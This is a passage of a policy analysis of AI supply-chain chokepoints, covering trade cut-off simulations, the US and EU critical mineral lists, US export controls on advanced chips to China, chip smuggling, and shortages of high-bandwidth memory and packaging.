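Producers then make less because their inputs no longer match. The inputs are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Suppose a factory spends half its input budget on coal and half on steel, and its coal supply falls to 73% of normal. Its usable bundle of inputs falls to

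1 ÷ (0.5/0.73 + 0.5) ≈ 0.84

of normal, slightly worse than the simple average of 0.865, because some of the steel is now of little use. The factory delivers less to its customers, who in turn produce less. The calculation repeats until output everywhere settles.

Each country's loss is then the fall in its total output, as a share of what it produced before. For countries A and B, the measure of asymmetry is

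(A's loss − B's loss) ÷ (A's loss + B's loss)

An asymmetry of zero means both countries lose the same share of output, and a value near 1 means country A bears almost all the proportional loss. If China and the United States broke off trade, China would lose 1.37% of its output and the United States 0.56%, so with China as country A the asymmetry is (1.37 − 0.56)/(1.37 + 0.56), or 0.42.

| Pair | Loss to the first | Loss to the second |
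|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 1.37% | 0.56% |
| Canada and the United States | 9.30% | 1.01% |
| Mexico and the United States | 10.88% | 0.62% |
| Vietnam and China | 11.49% | 0.44% |
| Taiwan and China | 7.43% | 0.63% |
| South Korea and China | 5.55% | 0.86% |

The United States loses a smaller share of its output than its partner in all 79 of its relationships, and China does in all of its relationships except the one with the United States. In the median pair, one side loses 4.4 times as large a share as the other. The two shares are close to equal in only about one pair in seven. Running a trade surplus makes little difference, since the United States loses a smaller share than China despite its large trade deficit.

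When the simulations were repeated with thirteen combinations of assumptions, at least 99% of the pairs kept the same stronger side. But much of the advantage of large countries arises because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy. Proportional losses are a reasonable guide to how much pain two governments would feel, but a poor guide to what each could do to the other's AI industry.

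Most of the world's advanced accelerators depend on a Taiwanese factory, and the EUV machines that print their finest patterns all come from ASML in the Netherlands. Yet in the simulation, Taiwan ranks 23rd among the 25 largest economies by its average advantage over its partners, weighted by trade, and the Netherlands ranks 13th. The table behind the simulation has only fifty industries, so it groups Taiwan's most advanced chips with ordinary electronics and ASML's machines with other Dutch machinery. A buyer that can't get an EUV machine is therefore treated as having lost some machinery, which it can replace from Germany or Japan.

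Dividing industries more finely wouldn't fix this on its own. The simulation applies the same recovery rate to every input, so even a buyer that gets all of an input from the banned country keeps 73% of it in the first round. That can't be right for an input that only one firm makes, though it may be a fair average for trade as a whole. The robustness tests don't address the problem, because they vary the rate for all inputs at once.

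Each loss includes lost customers as well as lost suppliers. About two-thirds of Taiwan's loss in a break with China would come from sales it could no longer make. China has that leverage over Taiwan as a buyer, and would have it even if it supplied Taiwan with nothing.

### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton and colleagues used 2019 data on trade and domestic output to estimate how much profit each country's producers would lose if the United States or China withheld everything it sells them. The estimate covers only what a target loses as a buyer. Unlike the trade simulation, it assumes producers have time to rearrange all their purchases, so it describes the medium term.

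Almost all of China's power comes from manufactured goods, and it provides very little of the world's finance. For the United States, financial services are an important source of power, even though most countries spend little on them. The estimates also cover an American coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In many countries this coalition supplies more than 80% or 90% of imported financial services, so a target that loses access has few other suppliers.

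These results depend heavily on how easily buyers can replace a foreign bank. Clayton and colleagues took elasticities of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance from earlier research and weighted them 70 to 30 to get 1.78. Suppose a country buys a tenth of its financial services abroad, nine-tenths of that from the coalition. If the true elasticity were 3 instead of 1.78, the loss from finance under their formula would be about a quarter as large. They call the available estimates noisy, but report that finance remains an important source of American power across the plausible range.

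By the same formula, if the coalition's share of imported finance fell from 90% to 80%, the loss it could impose through finance would fall by about a third. The authors call this an enormous loss of power, which seems a little strong, but a third is a large drop for a change of ten percentage points.

The estimates are of very little use for judging chips, because the main version groups everything except finance together, including accelerators, furniture and grain. The paper notes that this can hide China's position in rare earths and other minerals that chip-makers need. It hides the coalition's position in chip-making just as thoroughly. ASML, TSMC and all three makers of high-bandwidth memory are in coalition countries, but with an elasticity of 6 for goods, the model treats most of what they sell as easy to replace.

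The estimates also assume that all the coalition's members would refuse to sell together, but getting the Netherlands or South Korea to join a ban may be the hardest part of imposing one.

### How the United States chose its critical minerals

The U.S. Geological Survey's *Final 2025 List of Critical Minerals* (2025) names 60 minerals and guides the government's efforts to secure supplies. Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, describe the model on which most of the list is based. They examined 84 mineral products, some of them different forms of the same mineral, such as mined and refined copper. For each product, they simulated a year in which one producing country stopped supplying the United States, and repeated this for every producer the United States depends on. In total, they ran 1,205 scenarios and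 estimated the effects on 402 American industries.

Each scenario removes a given amount of the mineral from supply. The model then estimates how far the price rises and how much other producers can add, given their spare capacity. For countries without published capacity figures, the model assumes that the highest output of the past five years was 80% of capacity. It allows six months for producers to reach full capacity.

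The remaining supply then limits what American industry can make. Each industry that uses the mineral needs a fixed quantity per dollar of output, whatever the mineral costs. A computer searches for the pattern of output that is closest to the original and possible with the remaining supply. The expected loss from that scenario is the resulting fall in American GDP multiplied by the probability of the cut-off.

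If Russia stopped supplying palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters, the price would rise by 24%, the available quantity would fall by about 5%, and American GDP would fall by $991 million. The probability of such a cut-off is about 4%, so the expected loss is $40 million. The results for South Africa are similar, partly because each country could replace some of the other's missing supply. The simulations don't include both countries stopping at once, which would be much worse.

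| Mineral | Country that stops supplying | Loss if it happens | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarium | China | $4,498 million | 100% | $4,498 million |
| Rhodium | South Africa | $64,340 million | about 4% | $2,482 million |
| Gallium | China | $1,418 million | 100% | $1,418 million |
| Germanium | China | $805 million | 100% | $805 million |
| Neodymium | China | $383 million | 40% | $153 million |
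| Refined copper | Chile | $878 million | about 4% | $31 million |

The probabilities largely determine this order. Seventeen of them were set to 100% because China had already restricted or banned exports of those minerals. Nearly all the rest came from machine-learning models trained on past trade restrictions. If samarium, a rare earth, had neodymium's probability of 40%, its expected loss would be about $1.8 billion, and rhodium would come first. A probability of 100% seems too high where China requires a licence but still allows some shipments, because the scenario is a whole year with no shipments.

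Samarium's score has another weakness. Demand for samarium hardly responds to price, so the model would have produced an absurdly high price without a cap. The cap is the price that would wipe out the buying industry's entire value added. Only four scenarios required it, including the highest-ranked one.

Membership of the list is much less sensitive than the ranking. A mineral qualified if its total expected loss exceeded $2 million a year, a threshold set using a statistical method for finding natural gaps in the results. The scenario in which China cuts off gallium would fall below that threshold only if its probability were below about 0.14%. A mineral below the threshold could still qualify if the United States had only one producer of it.

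The agency proposed 54 minerals based on the model. Six more were added later for other reasons. The Department of War asked for arsenic and tellurium, the Department of Energy for uranium and the coal used in steel-making, and the Department of Agriculture for phosphate. The model's results had led to a recommendation to drop arsenic and tellurium. Tellurium did not qualify even though the model treated a Chinese cut-off as certain.

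The U.S. Geological Survey assessed the sixth, boron, by analogy because it couldn't model ferroboron, a boron alloy. China controls 70% to 80% of the ferroboron market, as it does for three similar alloys that had passed the test.

The model's main gap for AI is that it counts only shortages of minerals that American industries buy. If a chip factory in Taiwan ran out of gallium, the United States would be hurt by the loss of accelerators, but the scenarios don't include a cut-off aimed at Taiwan. The $1.4 billion figure for gallium therefore estimates what American users of the metal would lose, and the cost of halting production abroad could be far higher.

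### European scores for the same minerals

The European Union's *Critical raw materials* (2024) has 34 entries. The American list is longer mostly because it names 15 rare earths and five platinum-group metals separately, while the European list puts them into three groups. With the same grouping, the American list would have 43 entries. Both lists include gallium, germanium, silicon, copper and tungsten. Only the European list has helium, and only the American one has indium, silver and tin.

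The European method classes a material as critical if it scores at least 2.8 for economic importance and at least 1.0 for supply risk, according to the *Study on the critical raw materials for the EU 2023* (2023). Economic importance reflects which industries use the material. The measures of supply risk that Blengini (2017) lists include import reliance, the recycling rate, the HHI and an index of how well countries are governed.

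These scores need far less data than 1,205 simulations, and a government can update them without estimating any elasticities. But they have no units, so a supply-risk score of 2 doesn't mean twice the expected damage of a score of 1, and a government can't use them to work out how much to spend on a stockpile. It can at least start that calculation with the American figures. If gallium's expected loss is $1.4 billion a year, a reserve that prevented all of it would be worth spending up to that much on each year.

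The two methods also treat time differently. The European Commission said its 2020 assessment used an average of the latest five years and did not forecast. If supply from an important country stopped in the last of those years, four years of normal trade would dilute the effect. The American model starts from a single year's data and adds later export bans, so its results reflect disruptions sooner but depend more on how someone interprets current events.

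The European list also depends partly on judgement. The thresholds are a choice, and the 2023 proposal automatically added materials that the Union considers strategic, whatever their scores. Like American officials, European officials wanted some materials on the list for reasons their method didn't capture.

### Where the five methods overlap

| Method | What it measures | Conditions it covers | Main judgements |
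|---|---|---|---|
| HHI by layer | How a market divides among firms or countries | Few holders | Where the market ends; firms or countries |
| Trade cut-offs | Both sides' lost output when two countries stop trading | Unequal harm | The same recovery rate for every input |
| Power of the United States and China | A target's lost profit without their products | Few holders; the target's half of unequal harm; the most a concession could cost it | Elasticities; who joins the coalition |
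| American mineral scenarios | Expected loss of American GDP | Need; slow supply; likelihood of refusal; the target's half of unequal harm | Probabilities; additions by other departments |
| European mineral scores | Economic importance and supply risk | Need; few holders | Thresholds; automatic additions |

None of the five measures covers lasting power, and only one gives any information about concessions. It sets an upper limit on them, because the holder may ask for much less or for nothing. The trade simulation is the only measure that counts the holder's own losses, but it is one of the two that distinguish least between individual inputs.

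Where these methods cover the "need" condition, they measure the economy's need for the input. For AI, the loss that matters is the number of accelerators a developer doesn't get, or the number of months a training run is delayed, and neither shows up clearly in GDP. EUV lithography has the highest possible HHI, but the trade table includes it under Dutch machinery without listing it separately, and no list of minerals could include it.

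The American mineral model is the closest to what an analyst of AI would want, because it ties output to a physical quantity and accounts for how fast other suppliers can expand. An analyst could apply the same approach to memory stacks and packaging lines, measuring output in finished accelerators instead of GDP. This would require knowing how much stock each buyer holds, how much spare capacity each factory has and how long a redesign would take. Much of that information is private, so the result would still rest partly on expert guesses.

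## Advanced chips: United States export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. This is the longest-running attempt by any government to exploit a chokepoint in AI's supply chain. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which grants export licences, said its early rules aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips that matter for military advantage. By December 2024 the aims had widened. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised them in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* as delaying China's development of advanced AI and weakening its attempt to build its own chip industry.

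These are aims of denial. A threat gives its target a way to avoid harm by complying, but nothing a Chinese AI developer could do or promise would get it the chips. The controls could therefore slow China down a great deal without giving the United States any say in how Chinese firms develop AI.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Nvidia is an American company, so the US government can forbid it to export a chip. A chip that Huawei designs in China and TSMC makes in Taiwan is harder to stop because it never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule addresses such cases. It can require an American licence for a foreign-made item if the item, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American software or technology.

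Nearly every advanced chip meets that test. Chip designers lay out circuits with software from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and TSMC's production lines depend on American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting material. Washington first used the rule on a large scale in 2020, against Huawei, and in October 2022 extended it to advanced AI chips for China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more versions of the rule. The same package also imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

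TSMC complies with the United States' export controls because it can't replace its American tools. This gives the United States leverage over TSMC and, through the company, over everyone who needs TSMC's chips.

The controls also depend on factories knowing whose chips they are making. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC. In January 2025 the Commerce Department required foreign factories and packaging firms to carry out new checks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). A factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise or the government has cleared the designer. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*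 that the government did not fully enforce these restrictions at first. It tightened them in November 2026.

### ASML's machines and the Dutch licence

The most secure part of the American position depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the United States doesn't make. They print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A factory with only DUV machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

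The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. It withheld the licence in 2019 after American lobbying. The United States has its own legal claim to control these exports, because ASML makes the machine's light source in California, but it has mostly relied on the Dutch licence. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of other chipmaking tools. Japan's rules took effect that July, and the Dutch rules, which cover the more advanced DUV machines, followed in September.

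The controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. Epoch AI reports that the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain about a factor of two behind until 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then.

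A chip designer can make up for lower density with larger dies, but those are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of flawless dies is

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose that D is 0.2. A die of 665 square millimetres then comes out flawless 26% of the time, and one of 400 square millimetres 45% of the time. Huawei made roughly this change between its 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks it did so to get more working dies from SMIC.

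DUV machines give the United States less leverage than EUV machines. Chinese factories can still buy some of ASML's DUV immersion machines, which print through a film of water, and Nikon of Japan makes them too. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban the export of all ASML's immersion machines to China. Four years into the controls, the United States still can't count on its allies to cooperate. Senators have also proposed to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

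### Limits that kept moving

| Date | Decision | Threshold or condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Processing score of 4,800 and links of 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Wider chip and tool controls | Score of 4,800 alone, or a lower score on a dense chip |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Licence for sales to China |
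| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Worldwide licences, with countries in tiers |
| April 2025 | Licence for Nvidia's H20 | No sales without approval |
| May 2025 | Government drops the diffusion rule | No enforcement |
| August 2025 | H20 sales permitted again | 15% of revenue to the government |
| December 2025 | President Trump permits H200 sales | 25% to the government |
| November 2026 | Controls on rented computing power | Total score of 12,000,000 in a data centre |

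A chip's processing score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, its best chip until 2022, did 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992. The October 2022 rule covered the A100 because it also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second without changing the chip's processing speed, and sold the modified version in China as the A800.

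A year later the Commerce Department dropped the condition on links. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, also tightened the rules on factory equipment. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of control began. Its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Manufacturers know from a threshold exactly what they may still sell, so the government had to choose between revising its limits repeatedly and accepting chips that came close to them.

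The diffusion rule was the most ambitious of these measures and the only one never enforced. It would have capped the computing power that most countries could import, while letting approved operators exceed the caps if they met security requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also covered the weights of some AI models, and that industry and partner governments protested. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't remove most of its text from the regulations until November 2026.

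Meanwhile, policy on sales to China changed direction several times. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports, citing Nvidia's results, that after the government demanded licences for the H20, Nvidia's sales of the chip fell by $4 billion in one quarter and it sold none in China. That summer the government agreed to allow H20 sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 it also permitted sales of the H200, whose score of about 15,800 is more than three times the original limit. It still did not permit sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

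EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records of licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026. The licences cover more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had passed the American controls, and the Chinese government was keeping them from Chinese companies that wanted them.

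### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could generally rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

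"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12,000,000, equivalent to about 760 chips comparable to the H200 or about 220 of Nvidia's much faster B300s. The limit is low enough to cover serious training work, since it is under 1% of the capacity of one large Chinese data centre. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites that function as one.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those countries if the exporter files reports. This favours American cloud companies, which can keep expanding in Malaysia while local rivals wait for licences.

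The rule came late for political as well as legal reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The US government was weighing the controls against a trade truce, and China had already shown that it could retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

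### China's share of computing power

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate counts chips by where they are located, so a Malaysian data centre serving Chinese customers counts as Malaysian. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

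Huawei now supplies more of China's computing power than Nvidia does, but it is far from replacing the chips that export controls keep out. Epoch AI compares the two companies' output in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
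| H100-equivalents in 2026 (estimate) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in the year.

The estimate also overstates what China can make alone. The 2026 total includes about 430,000 chips that use foreign memory from Huawei's stockpile or smugglers, and 80,000 more that use smuggled memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, which limits them mostly to one stage of running a model. Only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories.

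Memory is the immediate limit on China's AI chip output, but more memory alone would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's domestic supply in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, the 2028 gaps (11 × 9) mean that without foreign memory, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would still reach only about 11%.

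The gap is narrower per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best 2026 chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some uses. In practice, Nvidia's better software widens the gap again.

The controls caused only part of this gap. American firms would have outspent Chinese ones anyway, because they have far more revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The licences issued in early 2026 give a rough idea of what unrestricted sales might have added. If each of the 879,000 licensed chips matched an H200, they would have added nearly as much computing power as China's new supply from Huawei that year.

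### Less computing power and later models

In late 2026 the best Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, trail the best American ones by some months. This may seem too short a delay for a country with a seventh of the computing power. Some simple arithmetic shows why it isn't. Suppose that the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower, and that the effective computing power behind the best models grows by a factor of g each year in both countries. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

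lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

With R = 7 and g = 4, the lag is 17 months. If better algorithms also make each calculation three times as effective every year, and the follower learns of them at once, g rises to 12 and the lag falls to 9 months. The lag falls further if the follower uses a larger share of its chips for training than the leader, which also has hundreds of millions of users to serve. If this reduces the ratio between their largest training runs to 3, the lag is about 5 months. A follower can shorten the lag further by training its model on a leading model's answers.

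The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the controls could have delayed China. If they halved its computing power, they added six months to its lag at g = 4 and a little over three months at g = 12. These growth rates are assumptions, and the formula assumes that capability depends only on effective computing power. Still, it suggests that when AI improves fast, even a severe chip shortage delays the best models by less than a year.

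The export controls have left China short of chips, which has limited how much it can do with its models more than how good they are. With a seventh of the chips, China can run about a seventh as many copies of the same system. This hardly affects benchmark scores, because a benchmark needs only one copy. It would matter a great deal if AI agents did most research or most cyber operations, because the number of chips would then determine the size of the workforce. A country whose models were only a few months behind could have a workforce many times smaller.

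### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

The United States has never been able to stop every sale. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. These figures are very uncertain, and they exclude computing power rented abroad, which was mostly legal.

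Trade records may also reflect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though mismatched records can have innocent causes. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, uses Chinese government records and company data to trace restricted chips to Chinese users, including universities.

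Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had not knowingly diverted its technology. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that the Justice Department is investigating.

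Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which would help show how badly the controls had leaked, but McGuire complains that Huang gave no clear answer. McGuire also describes a weakness that doesn't depend on what Nvidia knew. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. A manufacturer's refusal to sell achieves little if the buyer can go to a reseller, and the manufacturer earns money on the chip either way.

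Smuggling is still too limited to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that China would need millions of chips to come close to the largest American companies. Smuggled chips are also poorly suited to the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of matching chips in one place. But smuggling that provides a third of the country's supply is enough to change how far behind its developers are.

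### A preserved lead or a faster rival

The case for the controls rests mainly on hardware figures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Huawei's expected output broadly supports this, since three million H200s equal more than three years of its production at the 2026 rate. The exports would also have allowed Chinese firms to build some of the world's largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

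The Council overstates its case elsewhere, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will make this year. The Council could drop the claim without weakening its argument, since Huawei can't increase its output a hundredfold in a year.

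Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Before 2022, Chinese AI developers had little reason to buy domestic chips, which were slower and had worse software. Once they couldn't rely on Nvidia, they had to buy them, and their engineers began to fix the software's faults. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. It also points out that China's chip programme began years before the AI boom, so the controls can at most have sped it up.

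A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome US export controls. Huawei would gain most if buyers believed this, and the production figures contradict it. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

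The H200s in Hong Kong are better evidence for the critics. Beijing was giving up a large amount of computing power that its own companies wanted, reportedly because it was reluctant to rely more on American technology. The theory of coercion predicts that a target will behave this way once it expects threats, even when buying would leave it better off in the short run. This reluctance also means Washington can't easily undo the effect by selling again. An offer of chips that Washington could withdraw next year is worth less than a steady supply, and American policy on the H20 changed twice within five months.

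The loss of American influence is harder to measure than the lost sales. Countries that buy chips also adopt the software, technical standards and habits that go with them, so a country that builds on Huawei's chips may stay with them. For now Huawei has too few chips to supply China, let alone the rest of the world. The loss would become serious if China made enough memory and logic chips to have a surplus for export, but Epoch AI's forecasts do not suggest that this will happen this decade.

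The controls probably preserved part of the American lead in computing power, and China has so far replaced only a small part of what they kept out. The argument that they will backfire is about the 2030s. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic from 2030 to get around its lack of EUV machines. If that works, the restriction on those machines, which has held up best of the controls, will become much less effective.

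### What the United States got for its leverage

The controls changed how Chinese firms build AI systems. Huawei designed a chip around slower memory because it lacked the faster kind, and it joins 384 chips into one system to make up for each chip's weakness. The controls also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to build models that need less computing power. These changes were ways of doing without the United States, not concessions to it, and they leave its government with less influence over the resulting systems.

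When Washington did bargain, it sought money and trade concessions. It took a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue. It also stopped sales of chip-design software to China in May 2025 and let them resume in July, under a truce that also eased China's curbs on rare-earth exports. There is no public record of it offering chips in return for safety tests, limits on dangerous capabilities or restraint in releasing models. Because nobody tried, we can't tell from this case whether the leverage would have been enough to obtain some of these or whether China would have refused, as it later refused the H200s.

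Washington has had more success with third parties. TSMC checks its customers on US instructions. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days or, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, "face future export restrictions". The targets of this threat have few alternatives, because Huawei can't supply comparable chips.

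The rule exempts AI systems that recommend products or posts to users, so a data centre in Malaysia can serve a Chinese online retailer freely but needs permission to help a Chinese developer train a leading model. The rule thus turns control of chips into power over who may develop advanced AI and where. The deadline is in February 2027, so it is too early to say how many operators will comply.

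| Link | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Held, more for quantity than quality | Chinese models are months behind on about a seventh of the computing power |
| Slow supply | Held | China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before 2030 |
| Few holders | Held for EUV, weaker for finished chips | One firm makes the machines, but many resell or rent out chips |
| Refusal | Broke in part | Smuggling, rented chips and repeated changes of policy |
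| Unequal harm | Held, with limits | China is more exposed, but it can retaliate |
| Concession | Untested on China, begun with third parties | No demands about AI, then the rule on data centres |
| Lasting power | Doubtful | Beijing turns down chips to avoid dependence |

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States, which suggests that a disruption would harm China more. But the estimate covers only chips, and American officials' hesitation over Megaspeed shows that they were also considering what China could do with other goods.

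An expert rating advanced chips for scarcity and control could reasonably call them a "binding" constraint with a "single point" of control. "Binding" fits China well, since its developers want more chips than they can get. "Single point" fits EUV machines, which one company makes and one government licenses for export, but it fits finished accelerators badly, because a chip can pass through several hands and countries after Nvidia sells it. The rating would also have been the same in late 2022, when Washington was blocking sales, and in early 2026, when it was approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips.

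## Accelerators, memory and packaging: scarce parts in the hands of a few firms

The firms that make accelerators and their parts could in principle decide which AI developers get chips, as Washington did with China. In 2026 a few of these firms held inputs that every large developer wanted more of. So far they have mostly used that position to make money.

To some extent a supplier has to choose between profit and influence. In the earlier example, a developer would accept demands that cost it up to $6 billion. If its supplier takes $5 billion of that through a higher price, the developer will accept further demands only if they cost it no more than $1 billion. A supplier that charges as much as its customers will pay has little power to threaten them, because they would be almost as well off without it. If it charges less, it gets more orders than it can fill and can choose which customers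 to favour.

### Why memory takes so long to add

An accelerator can calculate only with numbers that have reached its logic die, so memory often limits its speed. Suppose a model's internal numbers fill 200 gigabytes and the chip must read all of them to produce each word of an answer. If its memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can read the model at most 40 times a second, however fast it does arithmetic. It can serve many users in each pass, but its memory must then also hold all their conversations. Accelerators need advanced packaging to move data that fast.

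High-bandwidth memory is made by stacking several memory dies, with wires running up through the silicon. One faulty layer can ruin the stack, so taller stacks fail more often. If each layer comes out right 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks work but only 78% of twelve-layer ones. Samsung also expects larger dies and additional wiring steps in its next two generations to limit supply (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

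New factories take years to build. Micron is putting most of the increase in its investment into buildings because plants on new sites must be started so early (鲍, in *美光电话会*). SK Hynix is deliberately delaying some of its capacity. It plans to build the shells of its new factories early but open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires (권 and 박, 2026, in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). This protects the company from a glut, but it will prolong the shortage if demand is higher than expected.

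TSMC is short of capacity too. In July 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called its packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reports that the company's two most advanced chip processes were also in short supply in September. But *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, from the advisory newsletter techsoda, argues that the binding constraint has moved from packaging to memory.

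Buyers' behaviour supports techsoda. SK Hynix told analysts in October that some customers were switching to shorter memory stacks so that they could build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Twenty-four memory dies make two stacks of twelve layers or three stacks of eight. If packaging had been the only limit, shorter stacks would not have produced any extra accelerators. The switch also shows that designers can economise on memory, though each chip then has less of it.

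The shortage has at most slowed the growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, but Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers that year, so the shortage can't explain the whole slowdown. The estimate doesn't yet include Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin.

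### Where the money went

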